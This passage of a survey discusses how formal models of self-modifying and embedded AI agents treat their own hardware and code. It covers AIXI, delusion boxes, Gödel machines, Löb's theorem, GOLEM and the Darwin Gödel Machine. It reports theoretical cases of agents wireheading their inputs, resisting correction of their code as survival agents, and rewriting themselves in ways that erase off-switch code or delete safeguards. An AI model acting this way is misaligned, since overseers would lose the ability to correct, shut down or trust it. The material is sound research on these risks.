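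Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program can stop producing output because its calculation never finishes, which is not evidence that the agent will be physically destroyed. They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of distributing it among the possible continuations and uses a Choquet integral to value each policy under the worst distribution.

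If the lowest possible reward is zero, the two readings give the same values, because the worst continuation is then a run of zeros. They differ in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 half of the time and otherwise ends the interaction. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. If silence means death, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. But no reward in this environment is lower than 1, so if silence means ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The value of always choosing action 2 then rises to 4/3, and the agent chooses action 2.

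The ignorance reading, however, removes the reversal caused by shifting rewards. In the ten-step example with rewards between −1 and 0, the worst continuation after silence is ten steps at −1, worth −10, so the agent prefers living, which is worth −4. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. What counts as damage to AIXI therefore depends partly on how its designers interpret a gap in its probabilities.

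### Agents whose code the environment can change

In these models an agent keeps its policy intact until it dies. In 2011 Orseau and Ring began to study agents whose policy can change while they run. In their first paper, the environment could read the agent's code but not change it, and the agent could modify itself. An agent could then make itself unable to pursue its goals, which gave the theory a notion of mortality.

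The *Simpleton Gambit* page on LessWrong, a discussion site, describes a related thought experiment. An agent can earn more reward than it could any other way, but only by modifying itself so that it can take only some default action from then on. An agent that maximizes utility accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it gets very little and cannot recover. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that meets both conditions can still give up its planner if the score is high enough.

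In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau added a "delusion box", which stands for any means an agent has of altering its own inputs. The agent writes a small program that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. They compared four agents that differ only in what they maximize and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the delusion box |
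|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward over a fixed number of future steps | Reports the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | A one-time score for observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest string of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out | Makes no lasting use of it |

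The reward-seeking agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a box, and r̄ its expected reward (between 0 and 1) if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore starts using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds if r̄ is 0.5. The knowledge-seeking agent has no such reason to use the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from a program it wrote itself.

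Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and write the agent's code. At each step the agent proposes the code it wants to run next, and the environment returns the code that actually runs. To compare the four agents with something simpler, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step when its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise.

The survival agent's utility function is a fixed and unusually exact definition of a protected component. It specifies the text of a program, counts any difference as damage, and gives the agent nothing else to maximize. Like a ban on every change, it would make the agent resist a correction to its own code as firmly as an attack. Ring and Orseau show that the agent will stop exploring in some environments. If it comes to believe that an action deletes its code for one step, it never tries that action again, so it never finds out whether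 the danger has passed.

The reward-seeking agent can behave exactly like the survival agent, even though nobody has told it to protect its code. Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's program with only one other, a "simpleton" that sets the delusion box to output zeros. The original agent sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step, while still observing the real world through a separate channel. It then receives full reward exactly when its code is intact. This matches the survival agent's utility function, so the same policy is best for both. The argument applies to an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to eventually behave similarly.

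For the other agents, using the delusion box conflicts with staying alive. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its real observations with false ones, so it can't detect threats while it uses the box. It may first look for a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. Or it may pursue its goal in the real world, unless that is too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent has a reason to keep its code, because the simpleton would let unpredictable observations through. But to watch for threats, it must receive observations that it may fail to predict, and each failure lowers its score.

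The knowledge-seeking agent also avoids damage, since it has to stay intelligent to learn. But survival alone has no value to it, so it does not turn into a survival agent. Ring and Orseau conclude that it may be the best suited of the four to general intelligence. Designers still can't rely on it to protect the components they choose, because it values its planner as a means of learning but has no similar reason to value an off switch.

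Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems, and the equivalence with the survival agent assumes that there is only one replacement program. Their model also still partly separates the agent from the world. The environment stores the agent's code, but an infinitely fast processor outside the environment runs it, so an anvil could destroy the code but not the processor.

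### Altered memories

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment change an agent's memory but not its code. The agent can detect some forgeries by working out what it would have done at each earlier step. If its memory contains an action it would not have chosen, the memory is false. Wyeth's proposal for AIXI uses the same kind of recalculation but attributes the mismatch to interference with the agent's actions. The agent cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether its memory or its actions were changed.

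Many forgeries produce no mismatch. The environment can let the history grow for a few steps, delete half of the new steps, change the last observation that remains, and repeat. Every action in the resulting memory is one the agent would have chosen, and the number of undetected changes keeps growing. A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. But even with a clock, in some environments the prediction-seeking and reward-seeking agents settle into behaviour that a program can predict, so the environment can repeatedly invent a complete false past for them. Orseau and Ring argue that the knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool because nobody can consistently predict its actions, though they note a gap in the argument. Encryption does not help in general, because some environments give the agent no way to influence what its memory contains.

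Orseau and Ring also construct an environment in which a coin-tossing agent outperforms every deterministic one. The environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after each step and gives a reward only when the agent takes a different action from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent always takes the same action in the same memory state, so it never receives a reward. With two possible actions, the coin-tossing agent receives the reward about half of the time.

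These results limit any definition that relies on the agent's own records. A rule such as "the memory must contain what actually happened" identifies the right component and the right kind of damage, but even an agent with unlimited computing power may be unable to tell whether someone has broken the rule.

### Agents as bits on the environment's tape

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the outside processor in two steps. The first is a space-embedded agent, which keeps its code and memory inside the environment while a separate device still runs the code. Such an agent can in principle predict that humans will update its software or fit new sensors, which AIXI cannot. But it also loses a guarantee, because for any reward-seeking agent there is an environment that recognizes its code and always gives it zero reward, while giving every other agent the maximum.

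A space-time-embedded agent has no separate device, and the environment itself performs the agent's computations. One way to picture this is as a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, that has several tapes. One tape holds the agent, and the machine reads and writes it like any other. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's tape at step t. The value of a history is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], over all πₜ.

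Here ρ gives the probability of each possible next state of the tape, u is the utility function and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the starting program π₁ that leads to the highest value among programs up to some maximum length. The equation has no separate terms for actions or observations, since both are changes on the tape.

The programmers choose the starting program, and Orseau and Ring say that genuine choice exists only in processes like this one, which define the agent before it starts. After that, the environment determines everything that happens on the tape. The boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or disappear, and πₜ becomes a window on whichever part of the environment the utility function evaluates. Whoever defines the utility function and this window therefore decides which bits count as the agent at later steps. Orseau and Ring ask "Who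 is the agent?" and what it means for an agent to live or die, but they do not answer either question.

They give an example that comes close to defining a protected component. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple local rules, the agent begins as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as some critical part of it keeps a particular pattern, which they call its "heart", and 0 otherwise. Moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart, so a good starting program has to produce behaviour that avoids them.

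The condition is exact, but it leaves open which instance of the pattern is the agent's heart. Orseau and Ring allow the heart to drift away from its original cells. If the pattern counts as the heart anywhere on the grid, an undisturbed copy elsewhere will satisfy the utility function even while the rest of the agent disintegrates. If it counts only in certain cells, the agent cannot move its heart out of danger. Defining the heart by what it does for the rest of the agent would require a boundary around the agent, which the model does not supply.

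Enforcement also works differently here than in the server room, because the utility function only selects the starting program and need not appear anywhere inside the agent. An agent that does not contain the penalty cannot disable it. But to select the right program, the programmers would need to know ρ, an accurate model of the universe they live in, and Orseau and Ring admit that they greatly lack insight into ρ. Wyeth and Hutter think that Orseau and Ring's model captures all the problems of embedded agency but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a similar model to study agents that approve changes to themselves only after finding a suitable proof.

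### Joint AIXI

A more modest way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. Its programs print the whole history instead of receiving the actions as given, so its prediction for the next percept is

ξ(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ) = ξ(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) / ξ(a₁e₁…aₜ).

It then plans ahead for the highest expected reward, as AIXI does. Unlike in ordinary AIXI, a program also gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the agent's actions, so the agent treats its own behaviour as evidence about the world. For example, a program that models the robot's computer as an object in the room can gain weight by predicting what that computer makes the robot do.

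People had often assumed that this approach would fail, but hardly anyone had analysed it. The difficulty is that joint AIXI, like AIXI, is not among its own hypotheses, so none of them is exactly true. Wyeth and Hutter could find few useful guarantees about its actions, so they studied the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

In this worst case, joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and the environment sends the same digit back. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct digit never converges to 1, and the total probability it assigns to the run of correct digits shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI's total stays above a fixed positive number because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses and keeps its weight whatever the actions are.

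The failure disappears after normalization, which rescales the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one. If joint AIXI assigns probability 0.6 to the correct digit and 0.02 to the wrong one, leaving 0.38 unassigned, the normalized probabilities are about 0.97 and 0.03. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized predictions converge to certainty in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even when an adversary chooses the actions.

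Together, the two results show that the persistent shortfall is missing probability, because normalization would not help if joint AIXI kept favouring the wrong digit. On Martin and colleagues' reading, the agent keeps expecting to die in an environment that only repeats the agent's output. But normalization removes all of the missing probability, including any that corresponds to a real danger, so a normalized agent could predict its death only as a stream of blank percepts. The convergence theorem also assumes that percepts never stop, so it does not cover an agent that an anvil destroys.

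Joint AIXI might never choose the action sequences that defeat it, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would behave well if it chose its own actions in reasonable environments. They think the positive result probably does not extend to environments with an element of chance, but nobody has settled this. They would also like guarantees that Joint AIXI learns quickly, as AIXI does.

### Agents that are among their own hypotheses

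Other designs ensure that the agent's hypotheses include the truth about itself. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, even when those programs can consult the same device. It sometimes answers at random to avoid paradoxes. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, gave both AIXI and its hypotheses access to such an oracle. The agent's actions are then no harder to compute than its hypotheses, which removes the reason to treat them as an adversary's choices. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embeddedness, partly because an algorithm can approximate such an oracle with increasing accuracy. Its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

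Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts what it will do later and plans only one step ahead. Its designers have to choose a set of hypotheses that includes an optimal policy, and reflective oracles are one way to do this. Self-AIXI also assumes that its policy and its environment are independent, which makes it less general than joint AIXI. That assumption matters for hardware because a processor that is part of the environment and also produces the agent's actions links the policy to the environment.

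*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this independence. Its agents form beliefs about "universes", each of which contains the agent, its way of learning and everything around it. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses, and the paper uses reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition. The main application is cooperation. When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, it can treat its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The paper also suggests these agents as a theoretical model of current AI agents based on foundation models, which likewise predict both actions and percepts. Even with accurate predictions, whether an agent has a reason to keep any particular part of itself still depends on what it values.

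*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats an embedded agent as one of the computations simulated by an environment that can run any algorithm. It measures the agent's capabilities by the complexity of the agent's input and output behaviour, written as a string of symbols. A description at this level would still apply if the environment ran the same computation on different hardware, so a designer cannot use it to identify which processor to protect.

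## The Gödel machine and its axioms about its own hardware

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine whose program contains its own complete code and a formal description, down to single bits, of the computer it runs on. The machine may rewrite any of that code, but only after proving from the description that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

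In a Gödel machine, a designer can identify a protected component by its memory address and make its survival part of the goal. Every rewrite then comes with a proof that it serves the goal. This protects the component only if the axioms describing the hardware are true. The machine is also limited in what it can prove about later versions of itself.

### What the axioms describe

At each time step t, a string of bits s(t) records everything inside the computer, including its program, stored data, inputs, outputs and clock. Env(t) is the state of the world outside. The hardware turns one state into the next by a fixed rule:

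s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1)).

The program p is part of s. At the start, p has one subroutine that deals with the outside world, perhaps an ordinary learning algorithm, and another that searches for proofs. The goal is a utility function u, such as the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher starts from six groups of axioms.

| Axioms | What they assert | Example |
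|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each part of s, apart from the inputs, changes from one step to the next | The number that marks the current instruction rises by one unless the program jumps elsewhere |
| Reward | What computations and physical actions cost, and what certain inputs are worth | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | How the outside world may respond to the machine's outputs | The inputs follow an unknown probability distribution from a known set |
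| Uncertainty | The ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and text handling | The rules for calculating an expected value |
| Initial state | What memory contains at the start, including p | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | What the machine should maximize | Expected total reward |

The hardware and initial-state axioms together form the self-model. The program can contain these axioms without circularity because it can include a routine that prints the whole program. Demski and Garrabrant's point that an embedded agent cannot hold a complete model of itself still applies, because Schmidhuber's axioms are complete only for an abstract computer made of bits and leave out the physical material that stores them.

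### One rewrite, step by step

The searcher tests small programs called proof techniques. Each technique w has a starting probability P(w). In round i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^(−i), for at most 2^i × P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 first runs in round 3, for a single step, and in round 10 it can run for up to 128.

A technique builds a proof line by line. It can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or record the current contents of part of memory as an observed fact. None of its instructions can add an invalid step. The technique also writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would carry out the rewrite.

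An instruction called check() then examines the last line of the proof. The machine can switch only if this line is a target theorem, which has the form

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking takes time. If enough time remains, the machine changes the switchbit from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog. Switchprog can overwrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs, so it can replace the proof searcher and even the axioms.

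The searcher does not always have to calculate the two utilities, since it only needs to prove which is higher. But the proof must take into account that, without a switch, the old program keeps running and searching for other rewrites.

### The global optimality theorem

This comparison is the basis of Schmidhuber's main theorem, which applies to any utility function that can be formalized and assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Under these conditions, starting a rewrite that the machine has proved useful has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. This is because the value of waiting already includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so if one of them were worth waiting for, the target theorem would be false.

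"Globally optimal" has a narrow meaning here, because the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments no target theorem can be proved, and replies that humans are no better off when no proof exists. A more serious limit for protection is that consistent axioms can still be false. The theorem compares utilities in the world that the axioms describe, which may differ from the one the computer is in.

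The theorem also gives no part of the machine special protection. If pressing one lever as fast as possible earns the most reward, the machine may delete its own proof searcher. It may also replace its utility function, u, if it can prove that doing so is better according to the current one. The code that reads an off switch is therefore safe only to the extent that u penalizes its loss.

Schmidhuber also describes a version with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine makes any change that it can prove does no harm. This machine could erase a part that u ignores without gaining anything, whereas the strict version would need some gain, such as free memory.

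### When a hardware axiom is false

Here is a hypothetical case in which the utility function does count the loss. A Gödel machine with 1,000 hours left to run earns one point for each job it completes. The code that reads its off switch occupies 10,000 memory cells. The designers write into u that an hour's jobs count only if all 10,000 cells still hold their original contents. One of the hardware axioms covers storage:

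if no instruction writes to cell i during step t, then sᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ(t).

The machine divides its time between jobs and proof search, and completes one job an hour. The searcher finds a switchprog that drops the search and spends all its time on jobs, completing two an hour. The axioms imply that the hardware can never do more than two. Any other rewrite would take at least another hour to find, so the machine can prove

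switch now: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000
do not switch: at most 1 + 999 × 2 = 1,999.

Neither program writes to the protected cells, so by the storage axiom they keep their contents. The target theorem follows and the machine switches.

The jobs, however, heat the memory chips more than proof search did. At one job an hour, the chips stayed cool enough to hold their contents. At two jobs an hour, each cell has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of flipping from 0 to 1 or back. The chance that all 10,000 cells survive an hour is about 99%, but over 100 hours it drops to 37%, and over the full 1,000 hours to about 1 in 22,000. The true expected score after the switch is about 199 points, compared with the 1,000 the old program would have earned.

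The proof is still valid, because every line follows from the axioms. The definition covered the right cells, classified the right event as damage and assigned it a large enough loss. The protection failed because the axiom left out the effect of heat. More computing power would only have helped the machine find the same proof sooner.

A false storage axiom can also lead the machine to remove a safeguard. Suppose the designers had included a routine that regularly compares the protected cells with a backup and repairs any errors. The axiom implies that the routine takes time and never finds an error, so the machine could prove that deleting it is an improvement.

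A machine that kept its proof searcher could also run into a contradiction. It might prove from its axioms that a certain cell contains 0, then read a 1 from that cell and accept both statements as theorems. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove a target theorem for any rewrite. The optimality theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes consistency.

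### Vulnerable and growing hardware

A chapter of Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) covers AI systems that are embedded in the real world and have limited resources. His criticism, applied to the Gödel machine, is that the design does not model growth in the computer's resources or the computer's vulnerability to its environment. His earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), shows how easily a proof can leave out this vulnerability. It derives a result about self-modification that agrees with Schmidhuber's, but explicitly assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program.

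Schmidhuber's paper, last revised in 2006, partly addresses both points. On vulnerability, the rule F takes the environment as an argument, so the formalism can represent heat flipping a cell. One of his examples is a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and dies if its tank runs dry or it falls off a cliff. Its reward depends on how long it lives, so it has a reason to look after itself. This example covers the loss of the whole machine, but not a gradual change in its memory.

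He comes closer to the heat problem in a short passage on probabilistic hardware. He writes that all physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic Gödel machine should prove only that statements hold with a certain probability. This would remove the contradiction in the example, since observing a 1 does not contradict a high probability of 0. But the machine would still make the bad rewrite unless the probabilities were right. If the axioms gave each cell a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping per hour under either program, the machine would calculate an expected gain of about 1,990 points and would still switch. If an axiom linked the flips to temperature, there would be no proof that switching was beneficial. So the formalism can represent a vulnerable computer, but the designers have to know about the vulnerability in advance.

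Schmidhuber sees no reason why the machine should not add to its own hardware. A machine with a lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building a faster computer. To find that proof, it would need environment axioms that describe how to turn raw materials into processors. Its original hardware axioms would not cover the new computer, so the machine would treat it in the proof as part of the environment. A rule tied to addresses in the old memory would not apply to code moved to the new computer.

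Hibbard doubts that designers can prove the ethical properties of such systems. He proposes estimating and minimizing the probability of failure, using an agent that learns a model of itself.

### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine with true axioms would still have trouble approving a successor that searches for proofs as it does, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines a proof system as trusting itself about a statement φ if it proves "if this system proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, a system can trust itself in this sense only about statements that it can already prove.

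The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if the system proves L, then φ is true".

1. Suppose the system proves L. It can verify that proof, so it also proves that L is provable. From these two facts it proves φ.
2. The system can go through step 1 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
3. By assumption, it also proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true". It can therefore prove "if L is provable, then φ is true".
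4. This last statement is L. The system has now proved L, so by step 1 it proves φ.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. Let φ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Trust about φ then amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1. The Gödel machine therefore cannot prove the consistency that its optimality theorem assumes, unless its axioms are inconsistent.

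### Trusting a successor

Suppose a machine acts only after proving that the action leaves a protected block of memory intact. It considers building a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. To approve the successor in general, it must prove for every action b that if the successor proves b safe, then b is safe. Because the two use the same proof rules, the machine would have to prove that its own proofs of safety are correct. Löb's theorem implies that it can do this only for actions it can already prove safe.

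Checking a successor's every action in advance would defeat the purpose of building it, because a machine that already knew what its successor would do in every situation would not be building anything smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein observe this in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had made the same point in 2013, in the paper that described the problem as the "Löbian obstacle". Ideally, the machine would instead reason that its own methods are sound, that the successor uses similar methods, and that the successor is therefore sound too, but in a formal system of this kind, that reasoning leads to inconsistency.

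Schmidhuber argues that the design provides this kind of foresight, because proving a target theorem proves that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. Such a proof would establish that, but the machine may be unable to find one. For example, he expects it to be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. However, finding later rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are improvements, and to show that in general the machine would have to trust its future proofs. The switchprog in the heat example avoided this difficulty by dropping the proof searcher altogether.

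The obstacle does not by itself endanger a protected component, since a machine that cannot approve a successor leaves its code unchanged. But because of the obstacle, a strict proof requirement may block the improvements designers most want, which gives them a reason to relax the requirement.

### Ways round the obstacle

One partial solution gives each successor a slightly weaker proof system. The weakest system, T₀, is ordinary arithmetic, and each system Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A machine that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀ and can approve no more successors in this way.

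*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original agent then needs to approve only particular judgements, not every action the successor might take. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may change. That restriction creates a protected component and makes the proof problem easier, but it conflicts with Schmidhuber's aim of having no unmodifiable software.

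Others change the logic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences like L. The paper constructs two alternatives that avoid this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a system that estimates quantities from the arguments it has seen and revises them when it sees better arguments. Such a system could plausibly trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to conclusions that are open to revision.

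Probabilities might help for a similar reason, although Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same obstacles reappear in early probabilistic logics. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It studies when an agent's properties "tile", meaning that the agent has no motive to change them. The agents it studies maximize expected utility under updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

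Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. For every policy that includes rewriting itself, they define another that produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting. They assume "Policy Fairness", under which utility depends only on outward behaviour, so the two policies have equal utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent between the two policies, as under the relaxed version of Schmidhuber's inequality.

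Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its choices in one calculation never has to trust a later version of itself. They prove a similar theorem for an agent that chooses each response separately, but only by assuming that its choices never work against one another. They consider that assumption bold and unjustified, and describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

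They also ignore the details of the hardware, as long as it runs the software faithfully. The overheated memory breaks this condition. It can also break Policy Fairness, since two programs with identical outputs may produce different amounts of heat, and the hotter one may erase the code for the off switch.

### Gates that must give a verdict

The Gödel machine can search for a proof indefinitely, but practical systems usually need a yes or no on each proposed change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study procedures that always stop and either accept or reject a change. They prove that no such procedure can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. Their proof constructs a program that runs the procedure on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either decision is wrong.

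Letting the gate make random choices does not help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Requiring it only to pick one improvement from any list of proposals that contains one does not help either. A Gödel machine with true axioms and a time limit stays reliable by being conservative, so it would reject the self-referring program and miss an improvement.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates nearly restates Rice's theorem, a result about which properties of programs a computer can decide. Schmidhuber had already discussed that theorem and thought it mattered little for a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime. In line with this, Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees hold again if the gate runs each of a finite number of candidates for a limited time, but only for the score within that time. In one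 construction, every accepted change raises this time-limited score and lowers the true one.

The heat example shows how this could happen to a protected component. In a one-hour trial, the faster program would complete twice as many jobs, and the off-switch code would survive in 99 out of 100 such trials. A gate that relied on the trial would almost certainly accept the change.

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, 2025) shows that a change can also raise utility while making learnable tasks unlearnable, and proposes a two-gate policy that preserves the ability to learn. Coding agents that edit their own programs, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, replace Schmidhuber's proofs with test scores. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, found that an agent's score on coding tests can be a poor predictor of how much its later versions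 will improve.

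## Self-rewriting systems with fixed parts

A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its software once it has proved that the change is worthwhile. Designers can instead define the protected components as the parts that the system may never rewrite, and leave it free to change the rest. This approach doesn't need a penalty that outweighs the benefit of damaging those components. But it prevents only damage done through the system's own rewriting procedure.

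The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a design of this kind called GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), but nobody has built a full version. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a working program from 2025, edits its own code while its selection procedure and tests stay fixed.

### The components of GOLEM

In *GOLEM* (2014), Goertzel argues informally that a system with this design could keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. Designers can wrap GOLEM around different AI systems, which supply the first versions of its replaceable programs. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) lists eight components and distinguishes a "fixed GOLEM", in which some of them never change, from an "adaptive GOLEM", in which everything can change.

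| Component | What it does | In a fixed GOLEM |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Program | Chooses the system's actions | Replaceable |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely an Operating Program is to lead to a given future | Replaceable |
| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on a given objective | Replaceable |
| Memory Manager | Decides which records to store and delete | Replaceable |
| Historical Repository | Holds past observations, actions and internal states | Fixed structure, changing contents |
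| Goal Evaluator | Scores each possible future against the goal | Fixed |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have predicted the recorded past | Fixed |
| Metaprogram | Uses the Searcher to find replacements and installs the best | Fixed |

Suppose the Searcher finds a new Operating Program. The Predictor gives it a 90% chance of leading to a future that the Goal Evaluator scores at 10 and a 10% chance of one scored at 0, so its expected score is 9. If the current program's chances of the same futures are 70% and 30%, its expected score is 7, and the Metaprogram installs the new one. To replace the Predictor, the Metaprogram uses the Tester instead.

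The fixed parts depend on the replaceable ones for their information. For example, the Tester evaluates Predictors using the contents of the Historical Repository, which the Memory Manager controls. Suppose Predictor A is right in 95 of 100 recorded cases and Predictor B in 90. A new Memory Manager then deletes eight cases that A got right and B got wrong. A is now right in 87 of 92 cases (95%) and B in 90 of 92 (98%), so the Tester ranks B above A even though its own code hasn't changed.

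Testing against past records is also less informative when the system gains new actions, because the records may contain nothing similar. They also contain no case in which the whole system was destroyed. AIXI has the same difficulty estimating its chance of death from experience.

### What GOLEM assumes about its hardware

Goertzel described an earlier version in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). That version had no Memory Manager, and its Goal Evaluator stood outside the system, like a parent who keeps reminding a child of its original goals. The system's goal included preserving its architecture. Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its architecture as long as the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and "no one messes with the underlying hardware". He got partway through a proof but published only the conjecture.

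The hardware assumption leaves out much of what a designer would want to protect against. It excludes damage by a technician who pulls out a board, and it also has to exclude damage by the system itself. The Operating Program acts on the outside world, so a capable one might damage the computer that stores the Metaprogram without requesting permission from the Metaprogram, and write protection would not prevent this.

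Only the goal of preserving the architecture could do this. To apply it, the Goal Evaluator has to recognize the Metaprogram, the Tester and itself in each possible future and check whether they are still intact. GOLEM therefore still needs a definition of its protected components, now inside the Goal Evaluator, and the conjecture assumes this definition is correct.

A commenter, Tim Tyler, wanted a proof that the system would not "wirehead" itself, or tamper with its own evaluation to get a high score. Goertzel replied that the system could do this only by changing its architecture or its Goal Evaluator, so a proof that these stay the same would be enough. He did not account for errors in the information the Goal Evaluator receives. If the Predictor describes a future wrongly, an intact Goal Evaluator can give that future a high score even though somebody has disconnected the evaluator in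 it.

### What GOLEM gives up for stability

A fixed GOLEM cannot fully modify itself. If its designers made a mistake in the Tester, the system cannot repair it, however intelligent it becomes. Goertzel thought the fixed parts were basic enough to leave a lot of flexibility. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* nevertheless grants that an adaptive GOLEM would learn better, and calls it peculiar to permanently constrain an advanced system with requirements from a much less advanced one. The fixed version's advantage is that its safety looks easier to prove.

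The goal is also hard to keep up to date. Goertzel suspected that a formally defined goal would be fairly easy to preserve with modest limits on rewriting, and that the hard problem was building a Goal Evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes while keeping its spirit. If the Goal Evaluator can change, something has to judge the changes. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* he imagines a "grandparent" that sets the parent's goals, and accepts that the series has to end in something built differently, perhaps a human or hard-wired code.

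A second commenter, Bob Mottram, believed that systems with inflexible goals would eventually die out. Goertzel tended to agree about the long run but still saw a use for strategies that work for a while. He is less committed to fixed goals in his later work. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he treats gradual change as an alternative to stability. He wants systems that can upgrade their software and hardware in unforeseen ways while preserving certain critical properties.

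### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program around it. The program gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats the following steps:

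1. It selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have a better chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and edits its own code, which produces a new agent.
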